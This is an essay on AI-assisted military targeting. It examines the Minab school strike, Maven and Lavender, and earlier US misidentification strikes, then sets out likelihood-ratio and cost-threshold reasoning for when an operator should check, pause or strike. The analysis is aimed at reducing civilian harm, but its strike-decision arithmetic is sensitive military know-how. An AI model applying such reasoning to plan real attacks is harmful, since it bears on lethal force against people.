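US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That was about three times their average daily rate over the 38 days, during which they struck 13,000 targets. The aim was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the strikes, and according to The New Indian Express, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days.

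The clearest evidence of haste is about the preparation. The officials told Bloomberg that staff used to spend hours drawing up lists of proposed targets, but that before this attack staff did much of the work in several minutes with the Maven Smart System.

The school could not move, so only the campaign plan set a deadline for striking it. If anyone had had doubts about the building, Centcom could have taken it off the first day's list and still struck the neighbouring base, losing very little by the delay.

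The officials also pointed to cuts in the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had built up these teams under a 2022 plan. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. Such reviews were optional but had become routine. The officials couldn't say whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

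To estimate roughly what the cuts meant, suppose a person needs half an hour to compare each target with recent imagery and public information. A thousand targets would take 500 hours, which is fifty ten-hour days for one person, five for ten people, or one for fifty people. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the military's regional commands. They had other work, and some sites may need more than half an hour, but on these numbers it is hard to argue that a war of this size made the check impossible.

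### Old data, or too much trust in AI?

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error in the Iran school strike, and they blamed ordinary human failure in wartime. Albergotti's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blamed the people who compile target lists over many years. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

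A 1999 strike that did not involve AI is a strong precedent for blaming the data. During the Kosovo war, the CIA gave the US military wrong targeting data based partly on outdated maps, and the resulting strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September also blamed the old data, but added that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Staff had entered the site into Maven with the wrong classification, and Maven recommended it as a target. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

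After the strike, however, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, so the staff who expected such warnings in February were probably relying on a function that Maven did not yet have. If so, this was an error of omission, a kind of error that experiments have rarely measured.

The two explanations are mostly compatible. Every detailed account includes the outdated classification, and without it the school would presumably not have become a target. The evidence that reliance on AI contributed is weaker, because it consists of unnamed officials' judgements about colleagues. No published evidence shows a particular person skipping a particular check because of Maven. Officials may also find it convenient to blame software, as a contractor may to blame data. Still, the September account deserves more weight than the early assurances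 that technology played no part, because it comes from people who worked on the inquiry and was given much later than the March reports.

Albergotti's own article gives a reason to doubt his claim that AI would probably have avoided the mistake. Human reviewers normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. The tool best suited to finding a new wall was therefore available only after a person had seen something odd.

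Reports also disagree about what the language model in Maven did. The Decoder says that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets. People had misidentified a school as a naval base years earlier, and the software carried that error forward. Neither report attributes the error to image-recognition software.

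### How many died, and what the US has published

Airwars (2026) identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Other figures are higher or slightly lower.

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian officials, cited by The New York Times in March | At least 175 |
| UN and Iranian officials, cited by Livingstone in March | At least 168 |
| Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* | At least 165 |
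| Minab's prosecutor, in April | 156, revised from 168 |
| Airwars, updated in October | At least 157 |

The prosecutor's count includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Many bodies were so badly damaged that relatives and doctors needed DNA tests to identify them, which helps explain why the early totals were too high. Airwars' page still contains an older minimum of 152 alongside the newer figure. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), a broadcast of an NPR interview, gives the figure as 156. Sources disagree about whether two or three missiles hit the school.

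A preliminary US inquiry had found by March that the United States was responsible for the school strike in Iran. President Trump had suggested that Iran did it, and said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. That month CNN reported that a related intelligence review had been delayed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials say that the full inquiry has been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the inquiry's report until after the elections at the earliest. On 22 November, after the elections, the US still had not officially explained the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской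 Аравии* (2026), which summarises an article in The Atlantic.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, that this "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the attack a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment.

### Kunduz and Kabul

In two earlier US strikes, people made similar mistakes using live video, with no reported help from target-recognition software. The US military published at least the main findings of its inquiry into each strike.

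On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. MSF counted 42 dead. The crew believed they were attacking an Afghan intelligence headquarters, about 400 metres away, that Taliban fighters had occupied. According to the investigation that US Central Command released in April 2016, the crew had taken off early in response to an emergency, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. Equipment failures then cut some of their communications.

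The crew had the right coordinates, but they had moved to a more distant orbit after a suspected missile threat. From there, the aiming system directed them to an empty field. They looked nearby for a large building that fitted the description from the ground, and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates led to the correct building. This was a clear reason to stop and ask which building was right. The crew trusted the description instead, even though the American commander on the ground couldn't see either building.

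The crew had another chance to catch the error about a minute before firing, when they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. The headquarters had the list of protected sites, and MSF had given the US military the hospital's location only days before, but nobody at Bagram noticed that the coordinates matched. MSF telephoned about twelve minutes into the attack, but commanders did not understand their mistake until the gunship had finished firing, after nearly half an hour. Software is good at comparing coordinates with a list, so some automation might have saved the hospital.

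On 29 August 2021, a US drone crew fired at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul after following it for about eight hours. A suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport three days earlier, and the crew believed that the car's driver was preparing another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation and had been carrying containers of water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

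Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and that November blamed it on errors in execution, confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs) and breakdowns in communication. Intelligence had led the team to look for a white Corolla, and once they found one, they interpreted ordinary stops and loads as preparations for an attack. Eight hours of watching gave them more video of the same car but no new source that could identify the driver.

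Said also found that the video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch. He stressed that the child was easy to miss unless one was looking. He may be right, but the team were watching for a bomber, and it seems that nobody had the separate job of watching for children. Two minutes would have been enough to hold fire if someone had seen the child and been able to reach the person controlling the weapon. Said found no violation of the law of war.

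Neither inquiry attributed the misidentification to software, which suggests that removing automated identification would not be enough to prevent such attacks. Software could still make a difference, since an automated label on the Corolla could have strengthened or challenged the team's belief.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into an Israeli system called Lavender. Six intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender identified people rather than objects in images, but officers faced much the same decision about how far to trust an automated identification.

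According to the officers, the army checked a sample of Lavender's identifications, found that about 90 per cent were correct, and then approved its sweeping use. One officer said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval. By these accounts, the main check was whether the target was a man. This could reveal that the software had confused a fighter with a woman using his phone, but not that it had marked a male teacher or police officer by mistake.

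The 90 per cent figure is more informative than the confidence figure in the launcher case because it is the share of actual identifications that were correct. Even if it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men would have been wrongly marked. It may not have held, because one of Abraham's sources said the size of the list kept changing with the standard for counting someone as an operative. A looser standard would add weaker cases, and the accuracy of the earlier sample wouldn't apply to them.

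Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and over 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each. The difference partly explains why a force that wanted targets quickly would be tempted by the shorter check.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine independently whether each target meets the legal definition. What the analysts did matters more than whether Lavender is called a system, because a database that ranks or marks people can influence an analyst either way. The rules do not settle how the analysts worked, since an officer could be required to examine a target independently and still spend only 20 seconds on it.

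The officers' accounts are anonymous, but six officers gave them, they described their own work, and some admitted conduct that reflected badly on themselves. The accounts are good evidence that some reviews were very short. They don't show how many reviews were that short or which deaths resulted, so it isn't possible to say when someone could have stopped a particular strike.

Later reporting on automation hasn't settled this dispute. In 2026 the newspaper Haaretz described internal military documents about Server in the Sky, software on Israeli drones that detects and classifies targets in live video and determines whether to pass the information on. Israel reportedly used it extensively over Gaza. This software is much closer to the launcher case than Lavender is, but the reporting doesn't give an error rate or describe how long people spent checking the output.

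### Maven in Syria and Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of 18 November, describes an attack that apparently resulted from an automated detection. While US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, in 2019, most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. According to Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

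Barakat, one of three men in the vehicle, later said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. His two friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review.

If this account is accurate, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection gave no information about who was inside. The commander had reason to fear an unknown vehicle so close to a raid, and may have had only moments to decide. Without Maven, he might not have known about the vehicle at all, so automation mattered even though it made no error.

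Shabibi then examines how recorded civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia changed after Maven was introduced there. Manson dates its introduction at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, to December 2017. The developers had trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, which its integration lead described as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Shabibi's main finding is that harm increased, with no evidence that the technology reduced it.

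The increase is worth taking seriously, but the comparison can't show that Maven caused it. The number of US strikes that used Maven remains classified, so Shabibi can compare periods but not strikes with and without the software. Other things changed between those periods. In March 2017 President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. The number of strikes also rose steeply. Common Dreams' *At Least 12 Somali Civilians—Including 8 Children—Killed in Suspected US Airstrikes* cites 48 strikes in President Obama's eight years and 63 in 2019 alone.

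When the number of strikes rises that much, total harm can go up even as each strike becomes safer. Suppose one civilian died for every three strikes in the earlier period and one for every six in the later. Six strikes a year would kill two civilians, and 63 would kill about ten. Harm per strike would measure accuracy better, but if Maven helped the military find more targets, it may have been one reason for the extra strikes, and dividing by the number of strikes would hide that part of its effect.

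The counts are also small and incomplete. Airwars estimates that US strikes killed or injured at least 216 civilians in Somalia between 2007 and May 2025, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, and stresses that these are only the cases it could document. One or two strikes with many casualties, or a year in which local journalists reached more villages, could change the trend. The US military's own figures don't solve this problem, because it accepts responsibility only when it judges that the evidence implicating its strikes outweighs the evidence against.

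The more modest half of the result is better supported, since no public data show that early Maven protected civilians in Somalia. Early detections there were reportedly wrong more than half the time, which makes harm plausible but doesn't prove it. To test whether Maven harmed or protected civilians, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with similar strikes from the same months that did not.

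### Recurring failures, and the strikes nobody studies

In Minab and Kunduz, the attackers already had the decisive evidence. An analyst had logged the changes at the school in Minab, and a headquarters had the coordinates of the hospital in Kunduz. In Kabul, the child was visible in the video. More information would have helped less than getting this information to someone who understood what it meant and could stop the attack.

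The later checks also started from the first identification. Centcom's reviewers started with a site already identified as a Guard facility, the Kabul team with a car already identified as a bomber's, and the Kunduz crew with a description that fitted more than one building. Under these conditions, another reviewer adds less protection than it seems to, because of where each person's evidence comes from ("Which checks tell the operator something new?").

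Lists of failures like these are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same failures occurred in strikes on correct targets. Suppose that a force strikes 1,000 targets, 10 of them by mistake, and that staff skipped vetting for 8 of those 10. If they also skipped it for 792 of the 990 correct targets, the rate is 80 per cent in both groups, and vetting as they practised it made no visible difference. Investigators who examined only the mistakes would miss this and might conclude that skipping vetting was dangerous. For Minab, nobody outside the military knows how many of the other thousand targets had old imagery, no vetting and no review by the civilian-harm team.

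The known disasters are also a biased sample of mistakes. A strike on a school full of children attracts reporters, satellite analysts and the UN, but if a strike kills one farmer on a remote road, his family may be the only people who ever know that he wasn't a fighter. The US military initially defended the Kabul strike and acknowledged the error only after journalists had traced the driver's movements that day.

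Pauses that prevent a mistaken strike are the hardest cases to find. If an analyst had telephoned Centcom in February and somebody had deleted the school from the target list, there would have been no strike on it, no inquiry and probably no report. A pause that lets a real launcher escape is more likely to leave evidence, because the launcher may fire later. Commanders could therefore come to remember pauses mainly for the launchers that escaped. A person familiar with Maven's new checking functions told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or whether any was another school.

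## Which checks tell the operator something new?

The operator in the launcher case may have time for one more check, such as a second analyst's opinion, a view from another angle or a report from a nearby unit. Any of these might support the label "rocket launcher". The more likely it is that the check would have given the same answer if the vehicle were a lorry, the less weight that answer deserves.

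### The likelihood ratio

The standard measure for this comparison is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the identification is right divided by its probability if the identification is wrong. Multiplying the odds that the identification was right before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

The software's label also has a likelihood ratio, which was 9 in the earlier example. In the town where launchers are rare, that left odds of 9 to 49 that a labelled object was a launcher, a probability of about 16 per cent.

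Now a unit on the edge of the town reports seeing a launcher heading for the warehouse. Staff would expect such a report for 40 in 100 launchers and, because people make mistakes, for 4 in 100 other vehicles. The ratio of 10 raises the odds to 90 to 49, or about 65 per cent. Then someone finds a radar track that leads from the morning's launch site to the same street, with one short gap. If its ratio is also 10, the odds become 900 to 49, or about 95 per cent.

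Both steps assume that the new evidence is independent of what came before. If the unit had seen nothing itself and was relaying a message based on the software's label, it would have sent the same report whether or not the label was right. The ratio would then be 1, and the probability would stay at 16 per cent.

A ratio can also be below 1, which lowers the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. Staff might see men unloading pipes, which they would expect at perhaps 1 in 100 launchers and 30 in 100 other vehicles. That ratio is 1/30, which would reduce a probability of 95 per cent to 38 per cent.

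### How one source turns into several

Reports that repeat the same evidence usually look independent. Suppose a drone crew tells its headquarters about a possible launcher, the headquarters puts it in a summary, and a neighbouring unit reads the summary and warns of a launcher by the warehouse. The operator now has messages from three senders, all based on one box the software drew on one video. Two programs can agree because they processed the same image. An analyst can confirm that a site is military by looking it up in the database the software got it from. In Minab, the evidence that might have provided an independent check was in a system with no link to the target database.

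It is less obvious whether a check by an analyst who has already seen the label tells the operator something new. The figures below are invented, and all refer to vehicles that the software has labelled as launchers with 90 per cent confidence.

| What the operator hears | Chance of hearing it if the label is right | Chance if it is wrong | Ratio | Probability of a launcher afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
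| A report copied from the label | 100% | 100% | 1 | 16% |
| Agreement from an analyst who has seen the label | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 20% |
| Agreement from an analyst who has seen only the image | 90% | 45% | 2 | 27% |
| A ground unit's own sighting | 40% | 4% | 10 | 65% |

The ground unit would miss most launchers, yet its report is worth the most because it so rarely comes by mistake.

The 45 per cent for the analyst who has seen only the image applies to vehicles the software has already picked out as looking most like launchers. People are likely to find those harder to tell from launchers too. The same analyst might mistake just 9 in 100 ordinary vehicles for launchers.

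Many reports are partly copied from other reports. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI system that each hold a set of cues, and defines overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. When evidence is independent, the log of the new odds is the log of the old odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. When the two sources overlap, each should count for less, and if they are equally informative, the correct weight for each is 1 / (1 + overlap).

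If two reports each have a ratio of 10 and share no cues, both count in full and the probability is 95 per cent. If they share all their cues, each counts for half and the probability is 65 per cent, the same as after one report. If they share half their cues, the combined ratio is about 22 and the probability is about 80 per cent. An operator who ignores the overlap would put the probability at 95 per cent in all three cases.

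Kong and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, it can make a person less accurate with an AI than without one. If someone is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI has half of that person's cues and no others, giving full weight to both judgements reduces accuracy to about 79 per cent. This loss is small, and the exaggerated confidence is probably the greater danger when a commander wants near certainty before approving an attack.

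The same paper analyses data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from language models. They gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Such distrust can accidentally offset some double counting, but the data provide little evidence of whether people noticed the overlap.

People seem more likely to make the same errors when they see each other's answers than when they only share the same training. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams. Forecasters who could see their teammates' forecasts were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters from different teams, while those with the same training shared no extra errors. The teams may not have been random, so this is only an association. It still suggests that two analysts from the same course can usefully check each other if neither has seen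 the other's answer. Software that shows everyone its label removes that independence. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) points out that a flawed AI then becomes a common source of error for the whole group.

### A person and a program with the same poor image

Researchers often measure shared mistakes with a score called error consistency, which *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) defines as the extent to which two observers make errors on the same images. The score is 1 if both observers are always right or wrong on the same images, and 0 if this happens only as often as chance predicts.

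This score can make a serious overlap in errors look moderate. If software is right on 90 of 100 images and an analyst on 80, then by chance both would be right on 72 and both wrong on 2, for a total of 74 matches. If they actually match on 86, the score is (86 − 74) / (100 − 74), or 0.46, even though the analyst has missed 8 of the software's 10 errors. If the analyst had missed all 10, the score would still be only 0.62.

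Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared people with image-recognition models on blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted pictures of everyday objects. Mild distortion often led several people to the same wrong answer, and some of these "false leads" also misled the models. But people shared errors with one another more than with almost any model. A second analyst looking at the same hazy video may therefore be better at catching the software's errors than the first analyst's. Only four people judged each level of distortion, and aerial images of vehicles may produce different false leads.

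An experiment on face recognition comes closer to the operator's problem because it tested how well people catch software's errors. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people twelve pairs of faces each. Nine pairs were different people whom a commercial algorithm would have matched by mistake. The reviewers didn't know what the algorithm had decided, so it couldn't have swayed them. They caught some of the false matches, but fewer of those that would have passed a stricter matching threshold.

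If the same holds for vehicles, raising the minimum confidence from 90 to 99 per cent would give analysts fewer objects misidentified as launchers, but they would catch a smaller share of those errors. Reviewers also did better with some algorithms than with others, but this finding is less certain because each algorithm supplied only nine false matches and the researchers chose the highest-scoring ones in each band.

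People and software can make different errors. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four AI models whether photographs of the kind used in civil disputes were real or AI-generated. People's errors were largely uncorrelated with the models' errors, but the models' errors were strongly correlated with one another. On this evidence, a check by a second model would give the operator less new information than a check by a person.

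Although people and the models made different errors, neither group was reliable. People did no better than chance on fakes from the two strongest image generators. The models detected only 5.9 per cent of the fakes from one of those generators, but they never called a real photograph fake. Their verdict of "fake" was therefore strong evidence, but a verdict of "real" was nearly useless for that generator, because they gave it to every real photograph and 94 per cent of the fakes, a ratio of about 1.06. Because the strength of the evidence can differ this much between a source's answers, an operator needs to know the ratio for the particular answer received.

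People's agreement with a machine can be weaker evidence that it is right if they have seen its answer before judging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 text-based questions and took the most common answer from groups of three. When the model was wrong, groups without help were right 36.7 per cent of the time, while groups that saw three candidate answers from the model were right 20.6 per cent of the time. When the model was right, the groups that saw its answers did 7.3 percentage points better than those without help. If every question had offered just two answers, groups without help would have agreed with the model about 1.2 times as often when it was right as when it was wrong, compared with 1.05 times for groups with help. The researchers chose questions that models often get wrong and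 didn't establish that the help caused the difference, so these ratios are illustrations, not estimates for target identification.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, found the opposite pattern. People who had AI help made more varied errors than people without it. A majority vote raised accuracy from 67.8 to 70.5 per cent without AI and from 75.5 to 82.6 per cent with it. The gain with AI was closer to what independent errors would have produced. The AI may have corrected mistakes that nearly everyone made. Shared advice can therefore make a group's errors less alike, but an operator can't assume it will without testing the particular software and staff.

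The value of a simple second look at an overhead image depends heavily on the image. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Can be Deceiving*, studied building damage labels that 187 people, mostly school students, had assigned after disasters. After one reviewer had checked the labels, a committee still changed 7 per cent of those from drone images, 14 per cent from crewed aircraft and 21 per cent from satellites. The committee's final answers differed from 37 per cent of the original satellite labels, so the single review removed less than half of the disagreement. Professional analysts would presumably do better, and grading damage is harder than naming a vehicle. Still, the most disagreement remained in the satellite images, which were the coarsest and the kind for which a commander would most want reassurance.

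*LAION-C* (2025) found that the best vision models now match or outperform people on distorted images, though people remained competitive on some of the hardest. This may not hold for overhead imagery, where classifiers did much worse in the cloud tests by Lehmann and colleagues. An analyst's disagreement with the software is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't by itself show that the software is wrong.

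The most useful check comes from a source that tends to be right where the software is wrong. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when human and AI errors are negatively correlated in this way, a decision-maker can find strategies guaranteed to improve decisions on average. A source that doesn't use the image, such as the ground unit, is more promising than another person at the same screen.

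### Six questions about the label

An operator with two minutes can't calculate all this, but can ask questions that serve much of the same purpose. The questions below are ordered by how much an answer could reveal for the time it takes. The order is a judgement about the launcher case, and the times assume that staff have the records open and somebody ready to answer.

| Question | Likely time | What the answer could change |
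|---|---|---|
| 1. Does anything contradict the label? | Seconds | One strong contradiction can outweigh several supporting reports |
| 2. Is this the same object as before? | Seconds | If not, earlier reports don't apply to it |
| 3. What produced the label? | Seconds | Reports from the same source count only once |
| 4. How old are the data? | Seconds | An old image may show something that has gone or changed |
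| 5. What else would look like this? | Up to half a minute | It gives the operator an alternative to test |
| 6. What would be visible if the label were wrong? | A minute or more | A new view can move the odds sharply either way |

The search for contradictions comes first because somebody may already know of one. A unit may have its own launcher in the street, or an earlier note may describe a pipe merchant's yard. People who expect a launcher tend not to look for contradictions, as the Kabul team's reading of ordinary stops showed, so it helps to ask one person to search only for reasons against the attack. Finding none only weakly supports the identification. If a quick search would reveal a contradiction for 30 in 100 other vehicles and 1 in 100 launchers, finding none has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 and raises the probability that the vehicle is a launcher from 16 per cent to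 21 per cent.

The second question tests whether the evidence the operator already has still applies to the target. If two vehicles changed places during the gap in the radar track, the track belongs to a different vehicle, and the figure falls from 95 per cent back to 65. Sari treats this individuation problem as a separate part of verification.

Asking what produced the label stops the operator from counting the drone video three times, though it doesn't by itself make a launcher any more or less likely. A specific answer, such as "software on this video, and nobody has checked it", is more useful than "intelligence", which could mean anything from a fresh sighting to a copied database entry.

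Checking the age of the data takes little time for a live video. For a building, this check would rank first. Sari notes that the British manual requires forces to review target lists constantly in the light of fresh information and changing circumstances. The operator needs the date of the observation, not just the date of the last review, because someone may have reviewed the entry last week using an image from seven years ago.

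The last two questions belong together because "not a launcher" is too vague to test, while "a lorry carrying pipes" suggests where to look. Suppose that staff viewing from the side would see launch equipment on 80 in 100 launchers and something similar on 10 in 100 of the other vehicles that the software labels as launchers. Seeing it has a ratio of 80/10, or 8, and raises the probability that the vehicle is a launcher from 16 per cent to about 60 per cent. Not seeing it has a ratio of 20/90, or 0.22, and lowers the probability to about 4 per cent. Another minute of the same overhead view would probably not change the probability as much in either direction. A decoy might show the same equipment from every side, so if decoys are the main worry, the operator needs a different kind of evidence, such as the vehicle's earlier movements. The section "When should the operator pause, proceed or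 abandon the attack?" discusses whether these checks are worth the delay.

### When nobody knows the ratios

Arguably, no evidence in war is fully independent. The ground unit and the drone crew may both expect a launcher because the same morning briefing told them to look for one. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) acknowledges that researchers studying humans and AI often assume independent errors, and that shared weaknesses such as visual artefacts can make this assumption false. The ratios are also uncertain. Nobody has counted how often this unit mistakes lorries for launchers, so the 10 in the example is a guess.

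This objection is a good reason not to treat 95 per cent as a measurement. If each of the two ratios of 10 could be anything from 3 to 30, the final probability could range from 62 to 99 per cent, even before allowing for overlap. If staff put such guesses into a formula and showed the operator the result, they would be adding another misleading confidence figure.

Some conclusions don't depend on the exact ratios, however. A copied report adds nothing, no matter how many people forward it. An observation that is just as likely with a pipe lorry as with a launcher, such as long tubes on the back of the vehicle, also adds nothing. An operator who starts at 16 per cent and claims to have reached 95 per cent needs evidence about 100 times as likely with a launcher as without one. The claim has no basis if nobody can say what that evidence is.

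An analyst's agreement is also weaker evidence the more wrong labels the analyst accepts. Even if the analyst accepts every correct label, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of wrong labels accepted. Armed forces could estimate that share in exercises by including labels they know to be false. If analysts accept 1 in 5 of them, their agreement has a ratio of at most 5 and can't raise a 16 per cent chance that a label is correct above 49 per cent. To reach 95 per cent through agreement alone, an analyst would have to accept fewer than 1 in 100 of the objects that the software wrongly labels as launchers.

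## When should the operator pause, proceed or abandon the attack?

However good the checks are, the operator eventually has to decide whether a probability of 65 or 95 per cent is high enough to attack. Decision theory, the study of choices with uncertain outcomes, provides a simple way to decide by comparing the harm from wrongly attacking with the harm from wrongly holding back. This calculation is too crude to settle a real attack, but it shows how the probability, the possible harms and the remaining time affect one another, and when a pause is worth the risk of losing the vehicle.

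### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the probability that the vehicle is the enemy launcher the operator takes it for. Striking is a mistake if it isn't, which has a probability of 1 − p and a cost of W. Abandoning is a mistake if it is, which has a probability of p and a cost of M. The expected cost of striking is therefore (1 − p) × W, and the expected cost of abandoning is p × M. Striking has the lower expected cost when:

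p > W / (W + M)

Suppose a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed launcher, so that W is 20 and M is 1. The threshold is then 20/21, or about 95 per cent. At 90 per cent, the expected harm is 0.1 × 20, or 2.0, from striking and 0.9 × 1, or 0.9, from abandoning. Even an operator who accepts the software's 90 per cent as accurate shouldn't strike on the label alone.

Only the ratio between the two costs affects the threshold.

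| A wrong strike is as bad as | Strike only above |
|---|---|
| 1 missed launcher | 50% |
| 5 missed launchers | 83% |
| 20 missed launchers | 95% |
| 100 missed launchers | 99% |

If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed launcher, an operator who is 90 per cent sure of the target should abandon the attack. Over 100 such decisions, the operator would let 90 launchers go to avoid 10 wrong strikes. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must think a wrong strike is less than 9 times as bad as a missed launcher. Commanders would probably do better to argue about that ratio before an operation than to argue afterwards about whether the operator was "sure enough".

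### What a pause is worth

Now suppose the operator can hold the attack for one check, which catches 80 per cent of wrong identifications and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of correct ones. The operator will strike if the vehicle passes and abandon the attack if it fails. Let q be the chance of losing the vehicle during the check. At a probability of 90 per cent, the expected cost of pausing has these parts:

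| What goes wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The vehicle isn't a launcher, stays in view and passes the check | 0.1 × (1 − q) × 0.2 × 20 = 0.4 − 0.4q |
| It is a launcher and gets away during the check | 0.9 × q × 1 = 0.9q |
| It is a launcher and stays in view, but fails the check | 0.9 × (1 − q) × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 − 0.09q |
| Total | 0.49 + 0.41q |

If the vehicle is certain to stay, the loss from pausing is 0.49, about a quarter of the loss from striking at once. If it is certain to leave, the loss from pausing is 0.9, the same as from abandoning. So in this example pausing is never worse than abandoning and always better than striking at once.

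A probability of 97 per cent is above the threshold, so an operator with no check available should strike, with an expected loss of 0.6. Pausing to check has an expected loss of 0.217 + 0.753q. Of the 0.217, wrong strikes that the check fails to prevent account for 0.12, and launchers that it wrongly rejects account for 0.097. The second term is the extra loss from the vehicle getting away. Pausing is better than striking until q passes about 51 per cent. An operator who can check should therefore not strike at once just because the probability is above the threshold, if the vehicle will probably stay where it is.

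The same arithmetic gives the range of probabilities in which this check is worth making.

| Chance of losing the vehicle | Abandon | Pause for the check | Strike at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Below 82% | 82% to 99.4% | Above 99.4% |
| 25% | Below 82% | 82% to 98.1% | Above 98.1% |
| 50% | Below 82% | 82% to 97.0% | Above 97.0% |
| 80% | Below 82% | 82% to 95.9% | Above 95.9% |

If a vehicle's starting probability is below 82 per cent, passing this check will not raise it to the threshold for a strike. The launcher in the town starts at 16 per cent, and passing would raise it only to about 45 per cent. The operator needs stronger evidence, or several independent checks, before a strike makes sense.

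Waiting for a weak check can be worse than abandoning the attack. The analyst in the earlier example, who had already seen the software's label, agreed with 95 per cent of correct labels and 70 per cent of wrong ones. If the label has a 90 per cent probability of being correct, waiting for that analyst's agreement and then striking has an expected loss of about 1.45, even if the vehicle never moves, compared with 0.9 for abandoning. The operator would feel careful, but most of the mistaken strikes would still go ahead after the delay.

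### Abstaining, and testing in steps

Computer scientists have studied a similar choice for decades, called the reject option, which lets a program decline to classify an object. The best-known version, Chow's rule from 1970, assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty, c, to abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for a yes-or-no question. The program should answer "yes" if the probability is above 1 − c, answer "no" if it is below c, and abstain in between. With c at 0.2, it would abstain between 20 and 80 per cent. Probabilities of 88 and 96 per cent both lead to "yes", so an operator, like the program, needs only the range the probability falls in.

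Chow's rule assigns a penalty to handing a case over but doesn't cover what happens next. After a pause, the operator must decide the same case with more information and less time. The penalty for pausing also depends on the situation, since a minute's delay matters much more if the vehicle's engine is running than if it has a flat tyre. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a form of the rule in which the penalty for abstaining varies from case to case, which is closer to the operator's problem.

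*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that the error costs are usually unknown too. Target-identification software with a reject option would show "no identification" when its confidence was low. But Lehmann and colleagues found that confidence can stay high on bad images, so the software could fail to abstain when it should.

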